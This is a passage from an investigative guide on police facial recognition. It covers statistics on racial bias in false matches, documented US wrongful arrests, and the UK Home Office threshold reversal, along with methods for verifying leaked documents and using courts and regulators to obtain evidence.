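| Black people's share of faces scanned | Probability of eight or more out of ten |
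|---|---|
| 13.5% | 1 in 260,000 |
| 25% | 1 in 2,400 |
| 40% | 1 in 81 |
| 50% | 1 in 18 |

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 1 time in 20. By that standard, eight out of ten is significant unless Black people made up about half or more of everyone the cameras scanned. The force may have used a different comparison, but the small number of cases does not by itself justify its conclusion.

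This calculation assumes the ten alerts are independent, but they may not be. One poor watchlist picture can match several passers-by, and one passer-by can set off several alerts, as happened in the laboratory's test. If the eight alerts came from only three or four pictures, the evidence would be much weaker. An outside group could check by asking the force how many different watchlist entries and passers-by the alerts involved.

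Ten alerts are also too few to show how large the imbalance is. Even if the alerts are independent, the long-run share of false alerts involving Black people could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

They also cannot show what causes the gap. As in NIST's tests, part of it could come from whose faces are in the gallery, which here is the watchlist. A person wrongly stopped has the same complaint whatever the cause, but changing the software would not fix a problem that came from the watchlist.

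The missing numbers are fairly easy to collect. A force could publish the ethnic makeup of its watchlists, although Essex Police say they don't routinely collect this data. Observers could stand near the cameras and estimate the share of passers-by who are Black, at several sites and times of day. Judging ethnicity by eye is imprecise, but a rough estimate would be enough to distinguish 15% from 50%.

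## Finding people who were wrongly identified

People stopped by police beside a camera van usually find out why, but people arrested after a search of stored photographs may never learn that software was involved, and their lawyers may not either. In some of the known American cases, the person found out only because an officer mentioned "the computer" in passing.

### Why the person arrested may not know

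Police often leave facial recognition searches out of their reports. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) compared internal police records with the reports defendants could see. In Evansville, Indiana, police wrote that they had identified an attacker from his tattooed arms, long hair and earlier jail photographs. In Pflugerville, Texas, they wrote that they had used "investigative databases" to identify a man who helped steal $12,500 of goods from a beauty shop. Both departments had used facial recognition. In Coral Springs, Florida, every search result carried the message "Please do not document this investigative lead". A senior officer there said the department would disclose the source if someone asked in a criminal case, but defendants who don't suspect a facial recognition search have no reason to ask.

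Some reports are misleading as well as incomplete. A Louisiana detective swore that "a credible source" had pointed to Quran Reid, a 28-year-old who lived in Atlanta, when the source was facial recognition software. Reid spent six days in jail in 2022 and learned about the search during that time from his lawyer.

Police may know little about the face search that led them to a suspect. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, describe how a bank investigator sent a picture of a fraud suspect to Crimedex, a mailing list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The frauds took place in three Maryland counties, and she had never been to Maryland. The bank investigator told police in one county about the software, but told police in the other two only that someone had "recognized" her. She spent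 six months in jail in 2021. The detectives hadn't run the search, so a records request for their departments' search logs would probably have missed it.

If prosecutors drop the charges, the case usually ends before anyone has to explain in court how police found the suspect. A judge may then order officials to expunge (seal or destroy) the record. Expungement helps the person find work, but it also removes documents that an investigator could have found. In Jacksonville, Florida, a judge ordered officials to expunge a case against a man identified only as "Nick", but the police report survived, according to Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*.

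Other cases end in a guilty plea. The ACLU lawyer Philip Mayor told Fortune (2024) that defendants are under heavy pressure to plead guilty when they face both a match and a witness who picked them from a set of photographs, especially if they have a criminal record. Francisco Arteaga was arrested for a robbery after a face search and spent four years in a New Jersey jail awaiting trial. He maintains that he is innocent, but he pleaded guilty to a reduced charge so that he could go home to his children, and no list of wrongful arrests includes him.

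### Where investigators look

Investigators can start with someone who says police arrested the wrong person, or with a police department's records of its searches.

Defence lawyers are often the first to meet wrongly arrested people, but they may not know what to look for. Brooke Lima, a public defender in St Louis, had never heard of police using facial recognition until she read about it in a client's police report. She then researched the technology, spoke to an expert and looked up the few court rulings that mentioned it. If a police report doesn't mention facial recognition, a lawyer can look for other signs of it, such as a statement that police "identified" the suspect with no explanation of how, or a warrant from a state the client has never visited.

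Prosecutors may also reveal the software's role when they drop a case. Jalil Richardson, from North Carolina, spent more than 50 days in jail over a car theft in Jacksonville. Prosecutors cited a facial recognition match before dropping the case, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026). Richardson's time sheets showed that he was at work in North Carolina during the theft.

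Starting with police records takes longer but can uncover cases that nobody has complained about. Reporters request a department's search logs, match the searches with arrest reports and court files, then ask the defendants what police told them. Interviews matter because a court file may not mention an alibi that police never checked.

If a wrongly arrested person sues, the complaint is often the most detailed account of the investigation. But it presents only the plaintiff's side, and the parties may settle before a court decides what happened.

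### Robert Williams in Detroit

In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Five months later, an examiner at the Michigan State Police compared a still from the shop's dim security video with a database of 49 million photographs. The software returned hundreds of possible matches, and she picked Robert Williams's driving licence photograph. Her report included a warning in bold capitals that the match was not a positive identification.

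Detroit police put Williams's picture in a lineup of six photographs and showed the lineup to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not been in the shop during the theft. She chose Williams. In January 2020, officers arrested him on his lawn in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for 30 hours.

The New York Times' *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) describes how Robert Williams learned about the facial recognition software. Detectives showed him a still of the thief, and he held it beside his own face. One detective then said to the other, "I guess the computer got it wrong."

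Williams's family called defence lawyers, most of whom assumed he was guilty and quoted fees of about $7,000. His wife also used Twitter to contact the ACLU of Michigan, which took an immediate interest. On 24 June 2020, the Times published the story and the ACLU filed a complaint with the city. O'Brien (2020) pointed out in *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* that this was a rare case in which someone harmed by a false match had managed to discover it. Prosecutors had dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest but kept the option of bringing it again. The county prosecutor now apologised.

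This case, which the Times said might be the first known of its kind, was the first to receive wide attention but at least the third to happen. Police had already arrested Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Michael Oliver in Detroit after false matches in 2019.

Williams sued in 2021. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that the software had matched the thief to Williams's expired licence photograph but not to his current one. The detective left this out when he asked for an arrest warrant. He also didn't mention that the contractor had never seen the thief in person, or that she knew before the lineup that the lead came from facial recognition. Police had a licence plate from other thefts they thought the same man had committed, and it had no link to Williams. Detroit's police chief at the time called the detective's work "sloppy".

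Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 without admitting liability. The terms are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a match, or on a match and a lineup. They also need grounds independent of the match to put a person in a lineup. Examiners must report how many other pictures of the person the database held and when each was taken, which would have drawn attention to Williams's newer licence. The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

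The settlement also required the police department's civil rights division to review past cases. Within 180 days, it had to go through a log of searches starting in February 2017 and identify every arrest or warrant that followed a match, up to August 2023. For each one, the reviewers had to record whether any independent evidence supported it. If none did, the department had to tell the prosecutor, who could then tell the defence (ACLU, 2024). The terms of the review didn't require police to tell the people they had arrested or to publish the results.

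In 2026, a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the review was complete but couldn't immediately summarise its findings. The department also said it had no figures on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest. This is odd because the reviewers should have produced a list of such arrests covering more than six years. The agreement calls for a "written audit log", so an outside group could ask for that document by name.

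The new rules coincided with a fall in searches, from about 100 in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of the nine produced a lead.

### More than 1,000 investigations

The Washington Post carried out the largest search for similar cases. It spent six months requesting records from more than 100 police departments that had publicly indicated they used facial recognition to identify suspects. More than 40 provided some data, and 30 provided arrest reports or warrants. The records covered more than 1,000 criminal investigations in 15 states over four years.

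Post reporters searched court files for mentions of the software and contacted the defendants or their lawyers where they could. The vast majority did not know that police had used it. The reporters could not reach everyone, so a few more may have known.

Miami's police kept the most useful records. They had run 2,500 searches in four years, and those cases led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. By the Post's count, only 1 in 16 of the people arrested, about a dozen, had been told about the software. Police said officers sometimes used the software for other purposes, such as finding the social media accounts of someone they had already identified, but did not say how often. The share of people who should have been told and weren't may therefore be somewhat lower than the Post's count suggests.

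The county's chief public defender did not know which of his clients police had found through facial recognition until the Post gave him a list. The top prosecutor said police had not told her office in the vast majority of cases either. Police and prosecutors promised clearer disclosure, but the prosecutor's office would not commit to reviewing all 186 arrests. Disclosure seems practical, because police in Arvada, Colorado, supplied documents showing that they had disclosed every use since a state law began requiring it in 2022.

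A second article, The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), looked at what police did after a match. Reporters identified 75 departments that used facial recognition software, and 40 shared records of cases where it led to arrests. The records from 17 didn't have enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 had arrested people with no independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an unsupported result a "100% match".

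Nearly two thirds of the departments with usable records had made at least one such arrest. The share of their arrests that lacked evidence may be different, because a department with a single bad case counts the same as one with 50. The 23 departments are also not a random sample, since they kept detailed records and agreed to release them. Departments that refused may have been better or worse.

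### Eight arrests and the checks police skipped

The Post counted eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a face search. Prosecutors or courts dismissed all eight cases. The table lists evidence that police overlooked, never sought or handled badly, according to the Post, the Times, and Yu and Wessler.

| Person | Arrest | What went wrong in the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, February 2019 | DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another man |
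| Michael Oliver | Detroit, July 2019 | He had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the suspect |
| Robert Williams | Detroit, January 2020 | Police did not check where he had been, or show the lineup to a witness who was in the shop |
| Christopher Gatlin | St Louis, August 2021 | Detectives steered a victim who said he couldn't remember his attacker |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland, March 2022 | He said he was at a relative's house, and police pressed a probation officer to identify him |
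| Quran Reid | Georgia, November 2022 | He had a facial mole that the suspect lacked, and said he had never been to Louisiana, where the crime took place |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, February 2023 | She was eight months pregnant, unlike the suspect |
| Jason Vernau | Miami, July 2024 | Police did not check his bank account or the time of the transaction |

According to the Post's totals, as reported in Slashdot's *Arrested by AI*, police failed to check alibis in six of the eight cases, relied on problematic witness statements in six, and failed to collect key evidence in five.

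The case against Gatlin took the longest to fail. Two men had beaten a security guard on a railway platform near St Louis, and the best picture showed a face partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask. The software's manual called for a high-quality image, but detectives ran the search anyway. Eight months after the attack, they showed six photographs to the guard, who had a brain injury. He put Gatlin's aside and pointed to another man. A detective told him to think about the attacker's complexion and to imagine the men in a stocking cap, and the guard switched to Gatlin.

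An officer's body camera had recorded this, but the prosecutor learned of the video only months after the arrest, when the officer mentioned it under questioning. A judge threw out the identification in February 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. By then, Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release.

### The count in 2026

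Yu and Wessler listed 14 people in 2026. They left out Vernau but added seven others, including Kimberlee Williams and Trevis Williams, whom New York police had arrested despite the eight-inch difference in height. The other five were Jason Killinger in Reno, Javier Lorenzano-Nunez in Phoenix, Beau Burgess in Orlando, and two people whose lawsuits made the news that year, Angela Lipps and Robert Dillon.

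Lipps, who lives in Tennessee, spent about six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition to identify her as a suspect in a bank fraud, according to The Daily Record (2026). She is suing over the arrest.

Dillon lives in Fort Myers, Florida. Police arrested him in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. The software had flagged him as a "93% match", according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026). An officer or a judge could easily misread that score as a 93% chance that police had the right man.

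Action News Jax first reported Dillon's arrest in July 2025, and he sued in June 2026 with the ACLU's help. His lawyers say officers left evidence in his favour out of the warrant request, including licence plate records and the restaurant's order data (Hoodline, 2026). The defendants include the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office told the Georgetown researchers ten years earlier that it did not police its users.

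Police deny that the match was the only reason for Dillon's arrest. Biometric Update reports that two witnesses also picked him out of a photo lineup. Jacksonville's sheriff said he would not accept a match alone as probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American police need for an arrest.

Richardson's case became public a week before Dillon sued. He lost his job, his home and custody of his children, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*.

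In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue the detective who arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also denied the detective qualified immunity for now, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law.

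The judge found good reason to think nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. If other courts agree, officers who hide a face search will risk lawsuits. But the ruling only lets the case continue. The detective denies wrongdoing and may still win, and judges elsewhere don't have to follow the decision.

The detective worked in Florence, Kentucky, which the Post had named 22 months earlier. The Post's records showed that in four cases, Florence police had arrested someone after a facial recognition match, with no independent evidence. One case had ended in a guilty plea and three were pending. Osorio's may have been one of the three. The local prosecutor had defended the arrests, saying officers must be allowed to use common sense.

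Adding Vernau, Richardson and Osorio to the ACLU's 14 gives at least 17 people, not counting "Nick", who may already be on the list under his real name. Anyone compiling such a list from news reports has to watch for duplicates, because sources can disagree on names and dates. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* calls Dillon "Richard" and dates his arrest to 2023, while the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026) calls him Robert and dates it to August 2024.

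### A count without a denominator

The true number of wrongful arrests is almost certainly higher than 17. When the Post published its list of eight in January 2025, police had already made at least five others that the paper did not know about, including those of Dillon and Osorio. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become public. The ACLU's national list includes only one arrest from New York City, where the Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven. Unless the two groups define such arrests very differently, the ACLU's list is missing at least six people from that city alone.

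This doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many people police have arrested after a face search or how many of them were the wrong person. If the total were 100,000 arrests, seventeen wrongful ones would be about 1 in 5,900. But if outside groups had found only one in every 50 wrongful arrests, the real rate would be about 1 in 120.

Miami's 186 arrests are the closest available figure to a usable total. If Vernau was among them, the known share of wrongful arrests there is about 0.5%, but nobody has published a check of the rest. Convictions in Miami don't prove that the police arrested the right people, since innocent people sometimes plead guilty. Former Detroit police chief James Craig said that the technology used by itself would misidentify people "96 percent of the time", but he was estimating how the software would perform without human review, so his figure isn't a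 rate of wrongful arrests.

A proper estimate of how often police arrest the wrong person after a match would start with a random sample of those arrests. Investigators would then check each case for evidence that did not depend on the person's face, such as phone location data or stolen goods. Detroit's review covered every such arrest in its period, which is better than a sample, but reviewers checked whether police had independent evidence, not whether they had the right person. The review therefore can't provide this estimate, because some people arrested on weak evidence are guilty.

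The known cases are also unusual in ways that make them easy to discover. At least five of the 17 people lived far from the crime, and others looked obviously different from the suspect. Someone who lives nearby, resembles the suspect and can't remember where they were that evening would have much more trouble proving a mistake. Gatlin thinks he was at home with his family but can't be sure. The mistakes that a simple alibi check would miss are therefore the least likely to become public, which makes it hard to say how many wrongful arrests such a check would prevent.

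The same caution applies to race. Seven of the eight wrongly arrested people in the Post's count were Black, but three of the arrests were in Detroit, where all nine searches in 2025 were for Black men. In 2020, all but four of the people Detroit police were trying to identify were Black. Even software that was equally accurate for everyone would have misidentified mostly Black people there. The higher false match rates that NIST found for Black faces could make the disparity worse, but a list of arrests can't show by how much.

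### Software error or poor police work

Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* argues that the Post's cases mostly show failures by police. Vernau's arrest supports this view, because the software correctly identified him as the man in the video. A bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a genuine $1,500 cheque on the day of a $36,000 fraud. Checking the time stamp would have cleared him.

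In the other cases, the software's part is harder to separate from the officers'. The software looks for faces that resemble the person police are looking for, so the wrong person it finds is often a good lookalike. This undermines the checks that police most often rely on. A lineup normally tests a suspect whom police found through other evidence, such as a fingerprint or a tip. If software chose the suspect for his face, a witness who picks him may only be noticing the same resemblance. The psychologist Gary Wells told the Post that police who run such a lineup may in effect "trick" the witness. The two witnesses' choice of Dillon is therefore much weaker evidence than it sounds. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that involved a lineup tainted in this way.

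The order of the results can also influence the person reviewing them. In a 2012 study that the Post describes, fingerprint examiners were more likely to falsely match a print near the top of a computer's list, and face examiners work from similar lists.

Without the software, Maryland detectives would have had no reason to suspect a grandmother in Oklahoma. They also would not have arrested her if they had checked where she was. Both the search and the poor police work were necessary for the arrest, so blaming only one would be a mistake.

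The search can go wrong in two ways. If the watch thief's photograph was not in Michigan's database, every face on the list was wrong, and the examiner should have rejected them all. If his photograph was there, the software may have ranked it too low, or the examiner may have passed over it. To find out which happened, an investigator needs the full list of candidates and the identity of the real thief. Arteaga's lawyers asked for the list in his case, and an appeals court ruled that he had a right to information about the search. The New York police, who had run the search, declined to hand over the list.

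## Obtaining internal documents that show a known failure was withheld

Wrongly arrested people can show that somebody made a mistake, but rarely that police already knew the software was prone to it. Investigators need internal documents to show that. In December 2025, two newsrooms used such documents to show that British police chiefs had known for more than a year that face searches of the Police National Database were biased. The chiefs had reduced the bias, then reversed the change a month later.

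### From the upgrade to publication

The Home Office added face searches to the database in 2013 and upgraded the software in 2021. Its tests the next year found that the upgrade returned seven times as many correct matches, according to Liberty Investigates, a newsroom based at the civil liberties group Liberty. The tests also found more false positives for women than men, and differences between racial groups. Officials therefore had a warning about three years before the public did, along with evidence that the software had improved overall.

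In winter 2023, the Home Office and police chiefs commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to examine the software more closely. Work was under way to significantly increase the number of searches, and officials wanted to understand the bias before deciding what to buy next.

Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest the wrong person if the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, significantly reduced the bias by ordering a higher match threshold. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

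The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025, the same day it opened a ten-week consultation on facial recognition law and released a guide, a factsheet and a survey of public opinion. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* describes the release as "massive and poorly-communicated". The Home Office had already admitted the bias when Liberty Investigates and the Guardian published their story a week later. The table compares the Home Office's summary of the test with what the reporters added.

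| Subject | Home Office summary | Added by the reporters |
|---|---|---|
| When officials knew | They commissioned the test in winter 2023 | Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 |
| Size of the bias | It appears "in a limited set of circumstances" | False positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at some settings |
| Threshold | No number, and no mention of a change | Police chiefs raised it and then reversed the decision |
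| Effect on searches | If the right person is in the gallery, the software finds them over 99% of the time | The higher threshold cut searches with a possible match from 56% to 14% |
| Wrongful arrests | No figure | Forces had reported none by November 2025 |

The Home Office deserves some credit for commissioning an independent test and publishing the full results, which look much worse than its summary of them. But anyone who read only the *Summary* would have thought that officials had acted on the findings, and would not have learned that police chiefs had found a way to reduce the bias and then abandoned it.

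Officials told none of the bodies that oversee the police about the figures. They could argue that they were waiting for the final version of the laboratory's report, which is dated October 2025, but that might explain only why they didn't publish the figures sooner.

### How often the software was wrong

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them actors and police cadets. Some pictures imitated custody photographs, others were taken with a police-style phone or a digital camera, and others were the volunteers' own selfies. The gallery held about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

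The National Physical Laboratory measured false positives by running 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the gallery. The table gives the false positive identification rates at a threshold of 0.8, from the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

| Group | Searches that returned a false match |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
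| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| All men | 1.5% |
| All women | 3.8% |
| Aged 12–20 | 3.3% |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 30–41 | 2.2% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% |

About one in ten searches for a Black woman returned somebody else. Black women were 15% of the volunteers, but these rates imply that they accounted for more than half of all false matches. The average for Black people understates the error rate for Black women because the software wrongly matched Black men less often than men in general.

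The reporters' figure of "almost 100 times" compares Black women with white women. If the rate for Black women was 9.9%, the rate for white women must have been about 0.1%. That fits the 0.04% rate for all white volunteers if the errors involved only women, because women were about half of that group and their rate would have been about 0.08%, which rounds to 0.1%.

The gap is real, but the ratio is imprecise. White volunteers supplied roughly 1,600 of the searches, so a rate of 0.04% can hardly reflect more than one or two false matches, and one more could have cut the ratio by as much as half. Black women supplied about 590 searches, and about 58 of them returned a false match. Each volunteer supplied about ten pictures, so some of those matches must have involved the same women, but chance is still a very unlikely explanation for so large a gap.

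False matches were also probably more common in real searches at the same threshold, because the test gallery was only about 1% the size of the national database. The test gallery included about 30,000 pictures of Black women. The national database almost certainly contains more, since Black women would only need to appear in about 0.16% of its 19 million pictures.

At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches in the test. It still found 91.9% of the people who were in the gallery, including 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. The stricter setting therefore removed the racial difference in false matches but left a smaller difference in missed matches.

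These two kinds of bias affect different people. If the software misses a match, police may fail to identify the person in the probe image. A false match has no direct effect on that person, as the National Physical Laboratory points out, but it can make a suspect of someone else in the database, who may have no criminal record. Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the custody photographs include large numbers of people who were never charged.

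### Fewer leads or fewer mistakes

At the recent rate of about 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% would cut the number of searches returning a possible match from about 14,000 to about 3,500. The council's documents described the effect on police work as significant and negative. Forces complained that a "once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit".

Whether the chiefs were right to reverse the change depends on how many of the lost matches were correct, and the published figures don't include that number. The higher threshold was saving officers time and protecting innocent people if most of those matches were wrong, but it was making police miss many real suspects if most were right.

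On the laboratory's pictures, even a threshold of 0.9 would have removed only about 8% of correct matches. But those pictures were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Police often search with blurred CCTV stills, which score lower even when the match is right, so the higher threshold probably removed many correct matches as well as many wrong ones. The laboratory notes that police may need to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of their pictures.

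Police could have found out by taking a few hundred of the searches that lost their possible matches and checking how many of those matches later turned out to be correct. An outside group could ask for the same figures, or for any evaluation the council carried out before it reversed the decision.

Pete Fussey, the sociologist who had observed the London trials, told Liberty Investigates that the reversal raised the question of whether the technology is useful only if police accept its biases. That may have been true of this software when the pictures were poor. But besides choosing between the two thresholds, police could have replaced their 2020 version with a later one from the vendor, Cognitec.

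NIST's tests support the vendor's statement that the updates helped. Biometric Update reports that the false match rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 version of Cognitec's software to 0.5% in one the company submitted in 2024. Neither was exactly the version that British police use, so the figures are only a rough guide to what an upgrade would have achieved.

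The reporters' opening sentence says that forces complained about "a more accurate version" of the system. "Less biased" would have been a fairer description, because the council had only raised the threshold, which also made the software miss more people.

### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office responded to the criticism by saying that trained people review every match and that it had bought a better algorithm. It also asked the police inspectorate, which examines how well forces do their work, to look into the matter. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, which was also in the Home Office's favour.

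Human review was the most important of these safeguards, because police kept using the biased software. The laboratory tested only the software, so its report doesn't show how many false matches reviewers catch or whether they catch fewer for some groups.

In November 2026, the inspectorate published its findings on police forces and the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious organised crime. According to CaraComp, inspectors found that some officers had placed "excessive reliance on potential matches" without checking them enough. They also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

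These findings contradict the Home Office's assurance that nobody would take further action until trained officers had carefully reviewed the results. They don't show how often review failed, since "some cases" could mean a handful or thousands. But the software was most likely to be wrong about the groups it was biased against, so officers who trusted it too readily would have passed that bias on to the investigation.

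The gaps that inspectors found in police search logs also weaken the claim about wrongful arrests. A force can report such an arrest only if somebody notices the mistake and traces it to the software, which is difficult without a record of the search. The American cases show that people may spend months in jail before anyone connects their arrest with a face search.

Being questioned by police after a false match is also a harm, and nobody knows how many people this has happened to. Liberty Investigates had earlier found that forces ran more than half a million searches from 2018 to 2024, and suggested that thousands of suspects could have been misidentified. This is plausible if "misidentified" means that the software returned the wrong face, but reviewers would have rejected many of those faces before anyone contacted the people shown.

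The new algorithm is a stronger defence. The laboratory also tested software from the French company Idemia, which the Home Office plans to use in a new national matching service. According to Biometric Update, the software found everyone in the gallery and made no false matches for any group across a wide range of thresholds. On good pictures, at least, police using this software would not have to choose between finding suspects and treating groups equally.

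But the result depends on the setting. In its *Summary*, the Home Office says the new algorithm "can be used at settings" with no significant differences between groups. Police could still choose a looser setting if they wanted more leads from poor pictures, as they did in 2024. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold the old software was using. Unless they publish the threshold for the new algorithm, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the laboratory's results apply to the way police use it.

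The latest figures give no sign that police went back to a stricter threshold for the old software. A brief change to a stricter threshold in 2024 cut the share of retrospective searches returning at least one possible match from 56% to 14%. In the year to March 2026, the share was 74%. The inspectorate and the police chiefs may have counted differently, but 74% would be hard to reconcile with a threshold as strict as the one used in 2024.

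### The overseers nobody told

The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained on 5 December 2025 that nobody had told it about the bias. By then, police chiefs had known for about 14 months and the ICO for about a week. The ICO asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity". Regular meetings don't guarantee that a regulator will hear about a problem, since it may not know what to ask.

Elected police and crime commissioners, who hold local forces to account, made the same complaint. In their association's statement, APCC (2025), four of its policy leads said people had known about the failures "for some time" without telling the affected communities or "leading sector stakeholders". They agreed there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but attributed this to luck rather than design.

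The government also had a specialist commissioner for police biometrics and surveillance cameras, but the job was at least partly vacant for most of this period. When William Webster took it up in November 2025, the biometrics role had been empty for just under a year and the camera role for longer, according to Biometric Update. Webster said the Home Office's report confirming the bias was a reminder that oversight requires "timely publication of relevant research", and suggested the department consider how to keep regulators informed about known risks of bias.

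The independent body the Home Office has since promised could face the same difficulty unless the law requires police to report such findings to it.

### Checking documents and protecting sources

Reporters who receive internal documents first have to check whether they are genuine. They compare the layout, reference numbers and job titles with those in documents the organisation has already published. They also verify dates and figures against independent records, and look for a second person who has seen the same papers. These checks help because a forger would have more trouble getting dozens of minor details right than copying a letterhead.

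Readers can make one such check on the police chiefs' documents. According to the reporters, the September 2024 findings singled out women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The laboratory's full report gives higher false positive rates for the same groups, with a sharp drop after the age of 41. The Home Office also had a chance to dispute the reporters' account, but didn't do so in the reply they printed. Together, these points make a forgery very unlikely, though they don't prove that every quotation is accurate.

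A genuine document can still mislead if whoever supplied it held back others that put the decision in a better light, such as an assessment showing that most of the lost matches were correct. Reporters can ask the source, and then the organisation, what is missing. They should also disclose their own interests. Liberty's newsroom has editorial independence, but Liberty campaigns against police facial recognition, so readers may reasonably want to know about the connection.

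Checking that a leaked document is real can also expose the person who leaked it. In 2017, the American news site The Intercept received a secret report from the US National Security Agency about Russian attempts to hack election systems. The site showed the government a copy to confirm that it was real. Creases in the pages suggested to investigators that someone had printed the report and carried it out of the building. Only six people had printed it, and one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. A court sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

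Reporters can reduce the risk of exposing a source by describing or retyping a document instead of showing anyone the original. They can also remove hidden data from files and limit the number of colleagues who know the source's name. Many newsrooms accept documents through SecureDrop, a system that lets people send files without revealing who or where they are. None of this helps much if very few people had access to the document, or if the source contacted the newsroom from an office computer.

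In their story, Liberty Investigates and the Guardian wrote only that they had "seen" the documents. Readers can't tell from this whether an insider leaked them, someone let a reporter read them, or the council released them. The wording protects any source, but it also keeps readers from judging the motives of whoever provided the documents.

Once a story reveals that a document exists, other outside groups can request it under freedom of information law. The police chiefs' council accepts such requests. A request for correspondence from September to November 2024 about the threshold would be narrow enough to answer, although the council might argue that releasing the papers would harm policing. An official copy would let people check the quotations in context without putting a source at risk.

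British law gives reporters some protection. Under the Contempt of Court Act 1981, a court can't make them name a source unless this is necessary for justice, national security or the prevention of disorder or crime. The people who leak documents are more exposed. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects employees who report wrongdoing, but sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for going to an employer or a regulator. (Some of the newer laws on AI companies have their own rules for whistleblowers.)

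Before publishing, reporters normally send the organisation their main findings and give it a reasonable time to reply. This can uncover mistakes. It also helps if someone sues, because English courts may consider whether a newspaper sought comment when they decide whether it acted responsibly. The questions need enough detail for a proper answer but shouldn't quote anything that only a few people could have seen. Even a refusal can be informative. The Home Office declined to name the current threshold, which confirmed that the public still lacked the number it needed to interpret the laboratory's results.

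Leaked documents can also reveal a system the public doesn't know about. In June 2025, the technology site 404 Media used leaked emails to report that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had given its officers a phone app called Mobile Fortify that identifies people from their faces or fingerprints. That autumn, the site published details of an internal government document, which said that people could not refuse a scan and that the government would keep their photographs for 15 years, even if they were citizens.

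These papers showed that the app existed and what rules officers followed, but not how often the app was wrong. Evidence of a mistake came from a court case that 404 Media reported on in January 2026. An official testified that the app had returned two different names for the same woman.

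## Using courts and regulators to compel evidence

Officials can ignore a reporter's questions but usually have to answer a court's, which is how Mobile Fortify's mistake became known. Regulators can demand records that a police force would not show anyone else. But only certain people can use each legal route, and it produces only evidence relevant to the legal question in that case.

| Route | Who can start it | What it can bring out | Main limit |
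|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial review | Anyone with a strong enough interest in a public body's decision | The body's policies, its reasons and written evidence from its staff | The court decides whether the decision was lawful, not whether the software works |
| Civil claim | Someone who says the system harmed them | Internal documents and, in the United States, sworn answers from staff | A settlement can end the case before the evidence becomes public |
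| Criminal defence | A defendant | Details of the search that led police to them | A guilty plea or a dropped charge usually ends the inquiry |
| Data protection audit | The regulator | Records, interviews with staff and a view of the system in use | Outside groups can't start one or see everything it finds |
| Equality duty | Anyone who can bring a judicial review, or the equality regulator | Whether a public body checked for bias | A body can meet the duty and still use biased software |

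In a judicial review in England and Wales, the public body owes the court a duty of candour, which means giving a full and accurate account of the relevant facts, including those that hurt its case. The two sides don't normally exchange files. Witnesses usually give evidence in writing, so nobody cross-examines them. Claimants generally have to start a claim within three months, and they risk paying the other side's costs if they lose.

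A civil claim for compensation can reveal more about one person's case. Each side must hand over documents that harm its case as well as those that help it, and American lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before the trial. Osorio's lawsuit in Kentucky may now reach that stage. In England, however, a party generally can't use the other side's documents outside the lawsuit until they have been mentioned in open court.

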